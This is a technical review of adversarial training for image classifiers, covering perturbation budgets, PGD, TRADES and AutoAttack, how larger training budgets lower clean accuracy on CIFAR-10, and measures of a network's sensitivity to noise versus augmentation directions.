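# Adversarial training strength and clean accuracy: how larger perturbation budgets change the directions a network responds to

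## Adversarial training, its perturbation budget and the directions of an image change

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to keep its answer when somebody tampers with the input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each example to push the classifier towards a mistake, and the classifier learns from the altered version. The attack may change an input only up to a fixed limit, the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Most of the research concerns images, where a larger budget usually comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that a large budget makes a network's output steady under meaningless, noise-like changes but worsens its handling of meaningful ones, such as a shift or a rotation. Stating this explanation precisely requires a measure of how large a change is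 and a way to describe its direction.

### Adversarial examples and random noise

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a picture x that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network misclassify x + r. They found one for every picture they tried, and people could hardly see the difference. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

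*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why a faint change can do more damage than heavy noise. The classifier's score is a weighted sum w·x of n input values, so adding a change η to the input moves the score by w·η. An attacker who may alter each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. This raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out in the sum. Their expected total is zero, and its typical size grows only with √n. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal magnitude, the worst-case change moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of ±ε typically does.

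Over short distances, real networks are close enough to linear for the idea to work as an attack. The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse) depends on each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this attack gave one network an error rate of 89.4%. Training on such examples reduced the error rate under attack to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on random noise of the same maximum size. This gave little protection against the attack, with error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise.

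### Two ways to measure a change

The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") of an image change is the largest amount by which any single value changes. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation ball of an image is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. This ball is a cube in L∞, because each value can vary independently by up to ε, and round in L2.

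CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of this research, holds colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. Each value takes one of 256 levels, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The customary L∞ budget is 8/255, or eight levels up or down. If an attack uses the whole budget on every value, the L2 length of the change is

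‖δ‖₂ = √(3072 × (8/255)²) = (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set the L2 budget for the same dataset at 0.5 in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The corners of the cube are therefore about three and a half times as far from the original image as the surface of the L2 ball. But the ball also contains changes that the cube excludes, because an attacker can use the entire 0.5 on one colour value and move it by 127 levels. Because the two norms allow such different changes, a value of ε means little without its norm.

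### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches the ball for the change δ with the highest loss. E is the average over the data, and the outer minimum is the training, which searches for weights that keep this average worst-case loss low. When ε = 0, the only allowed change is zero, so the formula reduces to ordinary training.

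The formula limits only the size of a change, so it allows any δ inside the ball, whether it looks like static or like a faint shadow. It also keeps the label y fixed throughout the ball, on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows.

### Projected gradient descent

No one can solve the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs the loss. The attack starts at a random point in the ball around x. There it computes the gradient, which gives for each colour value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. It moves every value by a step α in the direction that increases the loss, and then projects the result back into the ball:

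xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In L∞, the projection Π moves each value outside its range to the nearest end of that range. In L2, it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Adversarial Training*, also require every value to remain a valid pixel value.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, measured in colour levels. A colour value of 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start sets it to 103 and the loss keeps rising as the value increases, the first two steps raise it to 105 and 107. The third would raise it to 109, so the projection sets it to 108, where it stays for the remaining steps. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the weights as if the altered picture were an ordinary training example, then attacks the next batch of pictures using the updated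 network.

Experiments can test whether seven steps of PGD come near the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely find a much higher loss, though rare points where it is much higher may still exist.

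### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation ball. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

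Weak attacks had flattered many published defences before Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack. They identified two faults in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the cross-entropy gradient can vanish when a network is extremely confident, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that have survived so far:

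- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which halves its step when progress stalls
- Auto-PGD on a loss that stays the same when the network's scores are scaled up or down
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the answer
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs

On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models. AutoAttack remains the usual final test. For instance, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses ten-step PGD to choose among versions of a network during training and AutoAttack for the reported result.

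The perturbation budget used in training can differ from the one used in testing. Lowering the test budget never reduces a fixed network's true robust accuracy, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. At a test budget of zero, robust accuracy is the same as clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Changing the training budget changes the network itself. The comparison in this report varies the training budget and keeps the test budget at zero. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes this comparison for CIFAR-10 networks trained with L2 budgets of 0, 20/255, 80/255 and 320/255. In the four benchmark settings of *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of matching or similar architecture.

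### TRADES

Under the min-max objective a network trains only on altered pictures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an alternative called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term is the loss on the clean image. In the second term, the penalty, f(x) is the network's predicted class probabilities, and D measures how much two sets of predictions differ. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The penalty does not include the label y, so a changed prediction increases it even when the original prediction was wrong.

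The TRADES objective comes from dividing the robust error into two parts. One part is the inputs that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation, and the other is the inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The weight β (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ) sets how much the second part counts. Raising β at a fixed ε also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Stronger" adversarial training with TRADES can therefore mean a larger ε or a larger β, and results for one do not automatically carry over to the other.

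### The Jacobian

The gradient in PGD describes how the loss, a single number, changes with the input. The Jacobian extends this to several outputs, as a table of derivatives with one row for each output and one column for each input. Multiplying it by a small input change δ gives the approximate change in the outputs.

The function with outputs f₁ = x₁² + 2x₂ and f₂ = −x₁ − x₂ has a Jacobian with rows (2, 2) and (−1, −1) at the point (1, 1). If both inputs rise by 0.1 from that point, the Jacobian predicts output changes of 0.4 and −0.2, and the true changes are 0.41 and −0.2. If the first input rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the predicted changes are both 0, and the true changes are 0.01 and 0. The function responds strongly to the first input change and hardly at all to the second, although the two have the same length in both L∞ and L2 and differ only in direction.

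A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs and ten outputs. Its Jacobian has ten rows, so at any image there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a small change leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Training can change which directions these are and how strongly the network responds along the others.

### A shift and a burst of noise as vectors

Subtracting a picture from its shifted copy, value by value, gives a list of 3,072 numbers. Random pixel noise is also such a list, so both are vectors in the same space, each with a length and a direction. A noise direction is a change with no meaning for the task, such as random static. An augmentation direction is the change produced by a label-preserving transformation, such as a shift, a rotation or a change of colour. The name comes from data augmentation, the common practice of adding randomly transformed copies to the training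 data. An augmentation direction depends on the picture, since shifting a ship alters different pixels from shifting a frog.

Shifting an image by one pixel can change it far more than the perturbation budget allows. If the left half of a 32×32 colour image is black and the right half is white, moving it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 96 colour values change by the full range of 1. The L∞ length of this change is 1, about 32 times the budget of 8/255. Its L2 length is √96 ≈ 9.8, against 1.74 for noise that uses the whole L∞ budget on every value. Photographs have softer edges, but shifting them can still exceed the budget. Leaving aside the border, the L∞ length of a one-pixel sideways shift equals the largest difference between any two horizontal neighbours, so a single pair more than eight levels apart in one colour puts the shifted image over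 the budget.

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) measured such distances over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, using scaled, rotated and shifted copies of the images. No copy fell within the usual budgets, although these transformations together are harsher than a one-pixel shift. People barely notice a one-pixel shift, but it can change a network's output. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested shifts that move the crop by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. The output of DINOv2, a large vision network, stayed the same under a random shift of this kind less than 85% of the time.

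The ball excludes the shifted picture but contains the first small step towards it. Blending the black-and-white picture with its shifted copy at a strength of 8/255, about 3%, gives an image exactly on the boundary of the ball. With linear interpolation between pixels, that blend is a shift of 0.03 pixels. An attack at the usual budget can therefore move the picture up to 3% of the way to a one-pixel shift, and doubling the budget extends this to 6%. Whole-pixel shifts come into training through the random crops of ordinary data augmentation, which Mądry and colleagues also used. A network that is steady over the first few hundredths of a pixel may not stay steady for the rest of the shift, because the Jacobian changes as the picture moves. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply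 robustness to rotations and shifts.

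## How clean accuracy changes as the training budget grows

Larger training budgets usually lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the size of the drop varies widely between experiments. Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a mid-sized image network, ResNet-18, at L∞ budgets from 0 to 12/255 in steps of 1/255, and a larger one, WideResNet-28-10, in steps of 2/255. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. *SORA* (2026) covers 4/255 to 16/255 for fast training methods, which use attacks that need less computation than ordinary PGD. One of these methods, N-FGSM, adds random noise to the image and then takes a single gradient step.

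All figures in the table are percentages for CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets.

| Source | Method and network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at the training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sridhar and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-18 | 0 | 85.6 | 0.0 | – |
| | | 4/255 | 88.1 | 36.2 | 65.5 |
| | | 8/255 | 84.6 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| | | 12/255 | 83.5 | 52.5 | 39.1 |
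| Sridhar and colleagues | PGD, WideResNet-28-10 | 4/255 | 88.1 | 41.2 | 70.8 |
| | | 8/255 | 85.2 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| | | 12/255 | 82.8 | 54.7 | 42.2 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | PGD, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| | | 16/255 | 64.9 | 46.2 | 26.7 |
| Addepalli and colleagues | TRADES, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| | | 16/255 | 75.3 | 35.1 | 10.1 |
| *SORA* | N-FGSM | 4/255 | 87.4 | – | 66.4 |
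| | | 8/255 | 79.1 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| | | 12/255 | 69.4 | – | 37.5 |
| | | 16/255 | 61.2 | – | 29.2 |

The sources used different attacks, so small differences in robust accuracy between them mean little. Sridhar and colleagues used twenty-step PGD, and *SORA* used ten-step PGD. Addepalli and colleagues used AutoAttack at 8/255 and GAMA-PGD, a hundred-step gradient attack, at 16/255.

Clean accuracy falls by 26 points between 4/255 and 16/255 with N-FGSM training, and by 16 points between 8/255 and 16/255 with PGD training. The drop in the first sweep is much smaller, but two of its features look unreliable. The first is the accuracy of the ordinary network at budget 0, which is 85.6%, far below the 93.0% that Bunzel gives for an ordinary ResNet-18. The network trained for only 50 epochs (passes through the training data), so it stopped before the first scheduled cut in learning rate at epoch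 75. This weak baseline probably explains why a small budget appears to help, with clean accuracy peaking at 88.8% for 2/255.

Clean accuracy levels off at the top of the range, staying between 83.2% and 83.5% for training budgets from 9/255 to 12/255. Over the same range, accuracy under a weak attack of 2/255 falls from 75.6% to 71.0%. For the ResNet-18 trained at 12/255, the first two levels of attack lower accuracy by 12.5 points, and the next two lower it by only 5.8. If the first two had lowered it by about as much as the next two, clean accuracy would be near 77%, so training at 12/255 may reduce clean accuracy more than the table suggests.

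Clean accuracy can also stay high because training has failed to make the network robust. TRADES loses only five points of clean accuracy when its budget doubles to 16/255, but its robust accuracy at 16/255 also falls, from 19.3% to 10.1%. *SORA* reports a starker case with a fast training method, MultiGrad. Between 12/255 and 16/255, MultiGrad's clean accuracy rises slightly, from 73.5% to 74.9%, while its robust accuracy drops from 36.7% to zero. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand the single-step attack used in training but not a multi-step one.

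### The gap on current benchmarks

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. It is a very large WideResNet-94-16, to which its developers applied MeanSparse after adversarial training. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, which is 5.9 points higher. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. The leading robust network has a clean accuracy of 78.8% and a robust accuracy of 62.1%, and the best ordinary model's clean accuracy is 12.2 points higher. Bunzel compiled these figures in July 2026, but the newest robust networks on the leaderboard date from 2024.

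Comparing adversarially trained networks with the best ordinary model mixes the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, Bunzel found a published accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training. The adversarially trained networks have clean accuracy 7.9 points lower on average, with gaps ranging from 2.2 to 15.8 points. For 30 ImageNet networks, the average gap is 8.5 points.

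No clean accuracy figure exists for an ordinarily trained WideResNet-94-16, and using a different network as the baseline can be misleading. The leading CIFAR-10 network at an L2 budget of 0.5 appears to beat its ordinarily trained counterpart by 0.2 points, but that counterpart is smaller, with 40 layers instead of 70 and half the width.

The loss of clean accuracy at a fixed budget has also changed over time. Among the listed CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, clean accuracy averaged 84.6% for those published in 2020, 93.2% for 2023 and 91.4% for 2024. About a quarter of the networks on the list used extra training data.

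### Training beyond the test budget

Sridhar and colleagues found that training with a somewhat larger budget than the one used at test time gave better robust accuracy. For ResNet-18, the best training budget was 4/255 for a test budget of 2/255, and 8/255 for a test budget of 4/255. For WideResNet-28-10 at a test budget of 8/255, the best training budget was 10/255, which gave 55.8% robust accuracy, compared with 53.7% for training at 8/255. They recommend raising the training budget until the error on held-out images starts to grow. A plausible reason is that networks are less robust on new images than on training images, and the extra margin makes up for the loss.

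Other results are less encouraging. *Make Some Noise* (2022) kept the test budget at 8/255 and trained single-step methods at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. GradAlign's robust accuracy improved the most, from 48.1% to 50.6%, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to zero when its training budget rose to 12/255. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), which also tested at 8/255, the networks trained at 4/255 were the most robust. The best training budget evidently depends on the training method, and even when a larger budget improves robust accuracy by a few points, clean accuracy can fall by many more.

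The budget also matters more for some training images than for others. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and identified boundary samples, which are images that the network classified correctly but misclassified after an attack of only 0.8/255. They then cut the budget for these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. Robust accuracy barely changed, and clean accuracy improved when the reduced budget was suitable. The same cut for the remaining images badly damaged robustness. Part of the loss in clean accuracy at 8/255 therefore comes from attacks on images that contribute little to robustness.

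### When training fails at very large budgets

Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that plain adversarial training can fail with large budgets. On MNIST, with budgets above about 0.35, the loss on attacked training images hardly fell. They reported the same problem on CIFAR-10 when they tried to train a ResNet-50 with budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate or the settings of PGD made little difference.

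The remedy was to train at a smaller budget first and then continue for five epochs at the larger one. Starting from the weights of an ordinary network did not help. On CIFAR-10, a network that moved from 8/255 to 16/255 had 75% clean accuracy and 32% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 87% clean and 18% robust accuracy for a network trained only at 8/255. A network that moved from 8/255 to 32/255 had just 33% clean accuracy and 16% robust accuracy at 32/255.

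On MNIST, by contrast, clean accuracy stayed at 98% when the training budget was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, while robust accuracy at 0.4 rose from 15% to 90%. A larger budget can therefore leave clean accuracy unchanged on an easy dataset. The limit on MNIST is 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey.

To see why the starting point matters, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the training loss along a straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. From a random start, the curve was bowl-shaped for small budgets but became irregular as the budget grew, so gradient descent could get stuck. From the weights of an already robust network, the curve was nearly bowl-shaped even at a large budget. Each plot covers only one line through a space of millions of weights, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the success of starting from robust weights.

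Clean accuracy at a budget of 16/255 depends on the training method. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 at this budget with plain PGD and got the 64.9% clean accuracy shown in the table. Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, raised this to 80.2%, with a robust accuracy of 50.9% at 8/255 under AutoAttack. It increases the budget gradually during training and, at the largest budgets, no longer requires the original answer throughout the perturbation ball.

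A version of the method without this relaxation shows the effect of the gradual increase alone. Clean accuracy was 71.6% when the budget was fixed at 16/255 and 77.2% when it rose from 4/255 to 16/255 during training, while robust accuracy at 16/255 fell only from 25.9% to 24.9%. The complete method recovered some of its clean accuracy by giving up more robustness. Its accuracy under GAMA-PGD at 16/255 was 22.7%, compared with 26.7% for plain PGD training.

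### Clean accuracy, the generalisation gap and robust overfitting

Low clean accuracy is easy to confuse with two other problems that researchers often discuss alongside it, but the three can occur separately. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between a network's performance on attacked training images and on attacked test images. Robust overfitting occurs when robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines during training, while the network keeps improving on the training images. The networks that failed to train at very large budgets underfit instead, doing badly even on the training images.

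Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 networks on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10, with budgets from 0 to 8/255. The robust generalisation gap grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255. During training on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, robust test accuracy rose for the first 100 epochs, then began to fall when the learning rate dropped. The error on attacked training images fell towards zero, and the gap widened throughout.

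Their theory offers a reason why the gap should depend on ε. For a simplified case with a convex loss and a single pass through n training images, they proved that the expected gap in loss is at most

2ε · L_z · L · α · T + (terms divided by n)

Here T is the number of training steps and α is their size. L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change, and L_z limits how fast the gradient used for training can change as the image changes. Two networks with nearly identical weights may have different worst-case images inside the same perturbation ball, up to 2ε apart, so their next training steps can differ noticeably even on the same original image. Two training runs whose data differ in a single image can diverge in this way, which makes the result depend more on the particular training set. At ε = 0 the first term is zero. The formula is only an upper bound, and its proof assumes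 a convex loss, which real networks do not have, so the measured gaps are stronger evidence than the proof.

A network can have a small gap and still perform poorly. When Wang, Liu and Gao added deliberately harmful noise to both the training and test images of CIFAR-100, stronger noise narrowed the gap but also lowered robust test accuracy.

Robust overfitting also makes published sweeps harder to compare, because the result depends on when training stops. Sridhar and colleagues kept the network from epoch 76 of 200, just after the first cut in the learning rate, while Addepalli and colleagues always used the final epoch.

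### Higher accuracy on bird recordings

Adversarial training sometimes improves performance on unaltered data. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise bird species from spectrograms, which are images of how a recording's pitches change over time. They measured mean average precision, which is high when a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not. Training with an L∞ budget of 0.1 raised a ConvNeXt network's score on clean recordings from 0.47 to 0.56.

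They chose the budget after trying five values on the same dataset, so that gain is probably overstated. On seven other test datasets, ConvNeXt's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.41. Its largest gain was from 0.37 to 0.44, and on one dataset its score fell from 0.24 to 0.23. A second network, AudioProtoPNet, improved from 0.38 to 0.42 on average.

The main difference from CIFAR-10, whose training and test photographs come from the same source, is that the bird networks learned from one kind of recording and were tested on another. The training recordings were selected and usually feature one clear call, while the test recordings came from stationary microphones that also picked up background noise and overlapping species. Training against small changes may have made the networks rely less on details that differ between the two kinds of recording.

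Heinrich and colleagues estimated the size of this shift for each test dataset and compared it with the gain. The rank correlation was 0.43 for attacks that raise the classification loss, the kind used for the scores above, and 0.75 for attacks that disturb the network's internal representation. With only seven datasets, neither correlation would be significant at the usual 5% level.

The size of the budget probably does not explain the different outcome. The spectrogram values are standardised, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, a budget of 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation.

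The training method may explain part of the gain. Unlike the ordinary networks' training, it combines TRADES, which keeps a loss on clean examples, with adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the network's weights during training in a direction that increases the loss. With attacks on the internal representation, ConvNeXt scored about 0.54 at every budget from 0.001 to 0.2. Since nearly the same gain appeared at a negligible budget, much of it may come from the weight perturbation.

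The bird networks also did not become robust at their training budget of 0.1. Under a PGD attack of 0.05, they kept less than 1% of their performance. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence about how much clean accuracy a network would lose by becoming robust at 0.1.

CIFAR-10-C allows a similar test with images. It contains CIFAR-10 test pictures degraded by noise, blur, weather effects and other common corruptions, so the test data again differ from the training data. Sridhar and colleagues measured average accuracy on these pictures at 66.0% for their undertrained ordinary ResNet-18 and 82.0% for the network trained with a budget of 2/255. Accuracy fell steadily at larger budgets, to 69.4% at 12/255.

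## The claim that larger budgets protect noise directions at the cost of augmentation directions

One explanation for the loss of clean accuracy is that training with a larger perturbation budget makes a network's output change less along noise directions and more along augmentation directions. Two photographs of ships differ far more in position, angle and lighting than in pixel noise. A network that reacts more strongly to those differences will misclassify more ships, even in unaltered photographs.

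*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (2020) makes an early claim close to this one, that robustness throughout the perturbation ball gives a network "invariance in wrong direction". The concern is that the network stops responding to what a picture shows, including changes that turn one class into another. This is a different fault from reacting too much to a shift, and although either can lower clean accuracy, they need separate tests. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) suggests the opposite about an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which seemed, in a few attacked pictures, to need more meaningful changes than an ordinary one before its answer flipped.

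### Two readings of "preserve"

The claim that a large budget "preserves" noise directions is ambiguous. It can mean invariance, where the output stays the same when noise is added to the image, so noise sensitivity falls as the budget grows. It can also mean retention, where the representation (the vector of activations at some layer) keeps information about which noise the image contained. In that case noise sensitivity rises with the budget, because activations that don't change with the noise contain no information about it.

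Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, give a framework that makes retention exact. An observer sees a layer's activations blurred by random noise of standard deviation σ, and has to tell an input from a copy changed by a small amount η. How well this can be done depends on

d′² = ‖Jη‖² / σ²

where J is the Jacobian of that layer. The further the activations move, the easier the two inputs are to tell apart, so for a fixed σ, retaining a change and being sensitive to it are the same thing.

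Both readings can be true of one network at different layers. Suppose a representation has two numbers, a class score and the amount of static in the image, and the final layer uses only the class score. The output is then invariant to static, although the representation retains it. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found a mismatch of this sort in small networks trained on MNIST with three kinds of adversarial training. Ranking the methods by robust accuracy could give the opposite order from ranking them by how stable their representations were. Researchers can also often reconstruct an image from an adversarially trained network's representation, so the representation retains much of the image, but this doesn't show that it retains static.

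Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss under attack, and that loss depends only on the network's output. The invariance reading therefore fits the training method better, and the theoretical arguments for the claim rely on it.

### Measuring the two sensitivities

A raw distance says little about sensitivity. If a network multiplied all its outputs by ten, they would move ten times as far under every change, yet its answers would be the same. Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, therefore divide by the typical distance between two images:

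sensitivity = E‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Here g gives the representation, x₁ and x₂ show the same object against the same background under two different transformations, and x and x′ are any two images. A value of 0 means full invariance, and a value of 1 means the transformation changes the representation as much as swapping in another image does. Speicher and colleagues used synthetic images of cut-out objects pasted onto landscapes because CIFAR-10 does not record the position or pose of the objects in its images.

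Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, define separate measures for noise and for smooth deformations of the image, using squared distances:

G = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩

D = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩

R = D / G

G is the sensitivity to random noise η, and D is the sensitivity to a deformation τ. z is another test image, and the angle brackets stand for an average, mostly the median. The noise has the same L2 length as a typical deformation, so R compares changes of equal size. Petrini and colleagues call R the relative stability, although lower values mean greater stability. The same formulas work for other augmentations if τ is a shift, a rotation or a change of colour.

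In these terms, the claim is that as the training budget grows, G falls and D rises, so R rises. A weaker version is that D also falls, but by a smaller factor than G, so R still rises. Under the retention reading, G would rise.

### Relative stability and test error

Petrini and colleagues measured R for networks with ordinary training. They built each deformation from sine waves with random amplitudes, which moved pixels near the centre of the image by about one pixel and left the border fixed. For much smaller displacements, the result depended on how the software interpolated between pixels.

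Before training, R was close to 1, so the networks reacted to deformations as strongly as to noise. After training, R in modern convolutional networks was mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Simpler networks did not become this stable to deformations. R grew during training in a fully connected network, and in LeNet, an early convolutional network, it fell below 1 only on CIFAR-10, to about 0.6.

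Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2√R, or 2% at R = 0.01 and about 6% at R = 0.1. The correlation between log error and log R was 0.97. Neither G nor D alone correlated with the error nearly as well. Better networks were more sensitive to noise, and G rose when the training set grew.

To explain this, Petrini and colleagues consider two training examples from different classes that lie close to the class boundary, on opposite sides, but differ greatly in ways irrelevant to the task. A network that ignores the irrelevant differences must change its output steeply to fit both examples, and its output then changes steeply everywhere along the boundary. Ignoring these differences therefore improves the network's accuracy but also increases its response to noise.

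Adversarial training instead pushes the network towards a small response. If G fell to a quarter while D stayed the same, R would quadruple and the fitted formula would give twice the test error. So the weaker version of the claim could be enough to explain a loss of accuracy. But the formula describes differences between architectures, all with ordinary training, and does not show that lowering G within one architecture would raise its error. Only measurements across training budgets can settle that.

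### An illustration with seventeen numbers

An invented example shows how a larger budget could produce the full pattern. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and each input consists of 17 numbers:

- The first is y + a, where an augmentation sets a to −1.5, 0 or 1.5 with equal chance.
- Each of the other sixteen is 0.25y.

A linear rule answers with the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. An attacker may change every number by up to ε.

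The sixteen small numbers sum to 4y, so the sign of their sum always gives the right label. The attacker can change this sum by at most 16ε, so the rule remains perfect under attack until ε = 0.25. Just above that budget, the attacker can give all sixteen numbers the wrong sign, and any weight on them only helps the attack. The best robust rule then uses the first number alone. That number has the right sign when a = 0 or a has the same sign as y. When a = −1.5y, it equals −0.5y and the rule is wrong, so clean accuracy drops from 100% to 2/3.

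Comparing the two rules fairly requires dividing each change in the score by the distance between the two classes' average scores.

| | Sum of the sixteen | First number alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 67% |
| Distance between class averages | 8 | 2 |
| Largest movement under attack | 16ε | ε |
| The same, per unit of class distance | 2ε | 0.5ε |
| Movement when a goes from 0 to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
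| The same, per unit of class distance | 0 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity to worst-case noise falls fourfold, and sensitivity to the augmentation rises from 0 to 0.75.

Switching rules protects against the attack but not against random noise. If each number changes by +ε or −ε at random, the sum of the sixteen typically moves by √16 × ε = 4ε, which is 0.5ε per unit of class distance. The first number moves by ε, which is also 0.5ε per unit. G, which uses random noise, would still fall from 0.5ε² to 0.2ε², because its divisor is the spread of all test scores and the augmentation widens that spread under the second rule. A network that has become more sensitive to augmentation can therefore appear steadier under noise than it is. R avoids this problem because the divisors cancel, and here it rises from 0 to 17.

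The outcome depends on how the example is built. If the first number were y and the augmentation disturbed the sixteen small ones instead, a larger budget would make the rule less sensitive to augmentation without reducing its accuracy. The claim therefore has to assume that augmentation disturbs the features the rule still uses at a large budget. The outcome also depends on excluding rules with a constant term. Just above ε = 0.25, one such rule, which outputs +1 whenever the first number exceeds −0.8, is as robust as the sign rule and has a clean accuracy of 5/6.

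The sixteen small numbers are also predictive but fragile, so the example fits the theory of robust and non-robust features equally well. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy under that theory in a simple setting.

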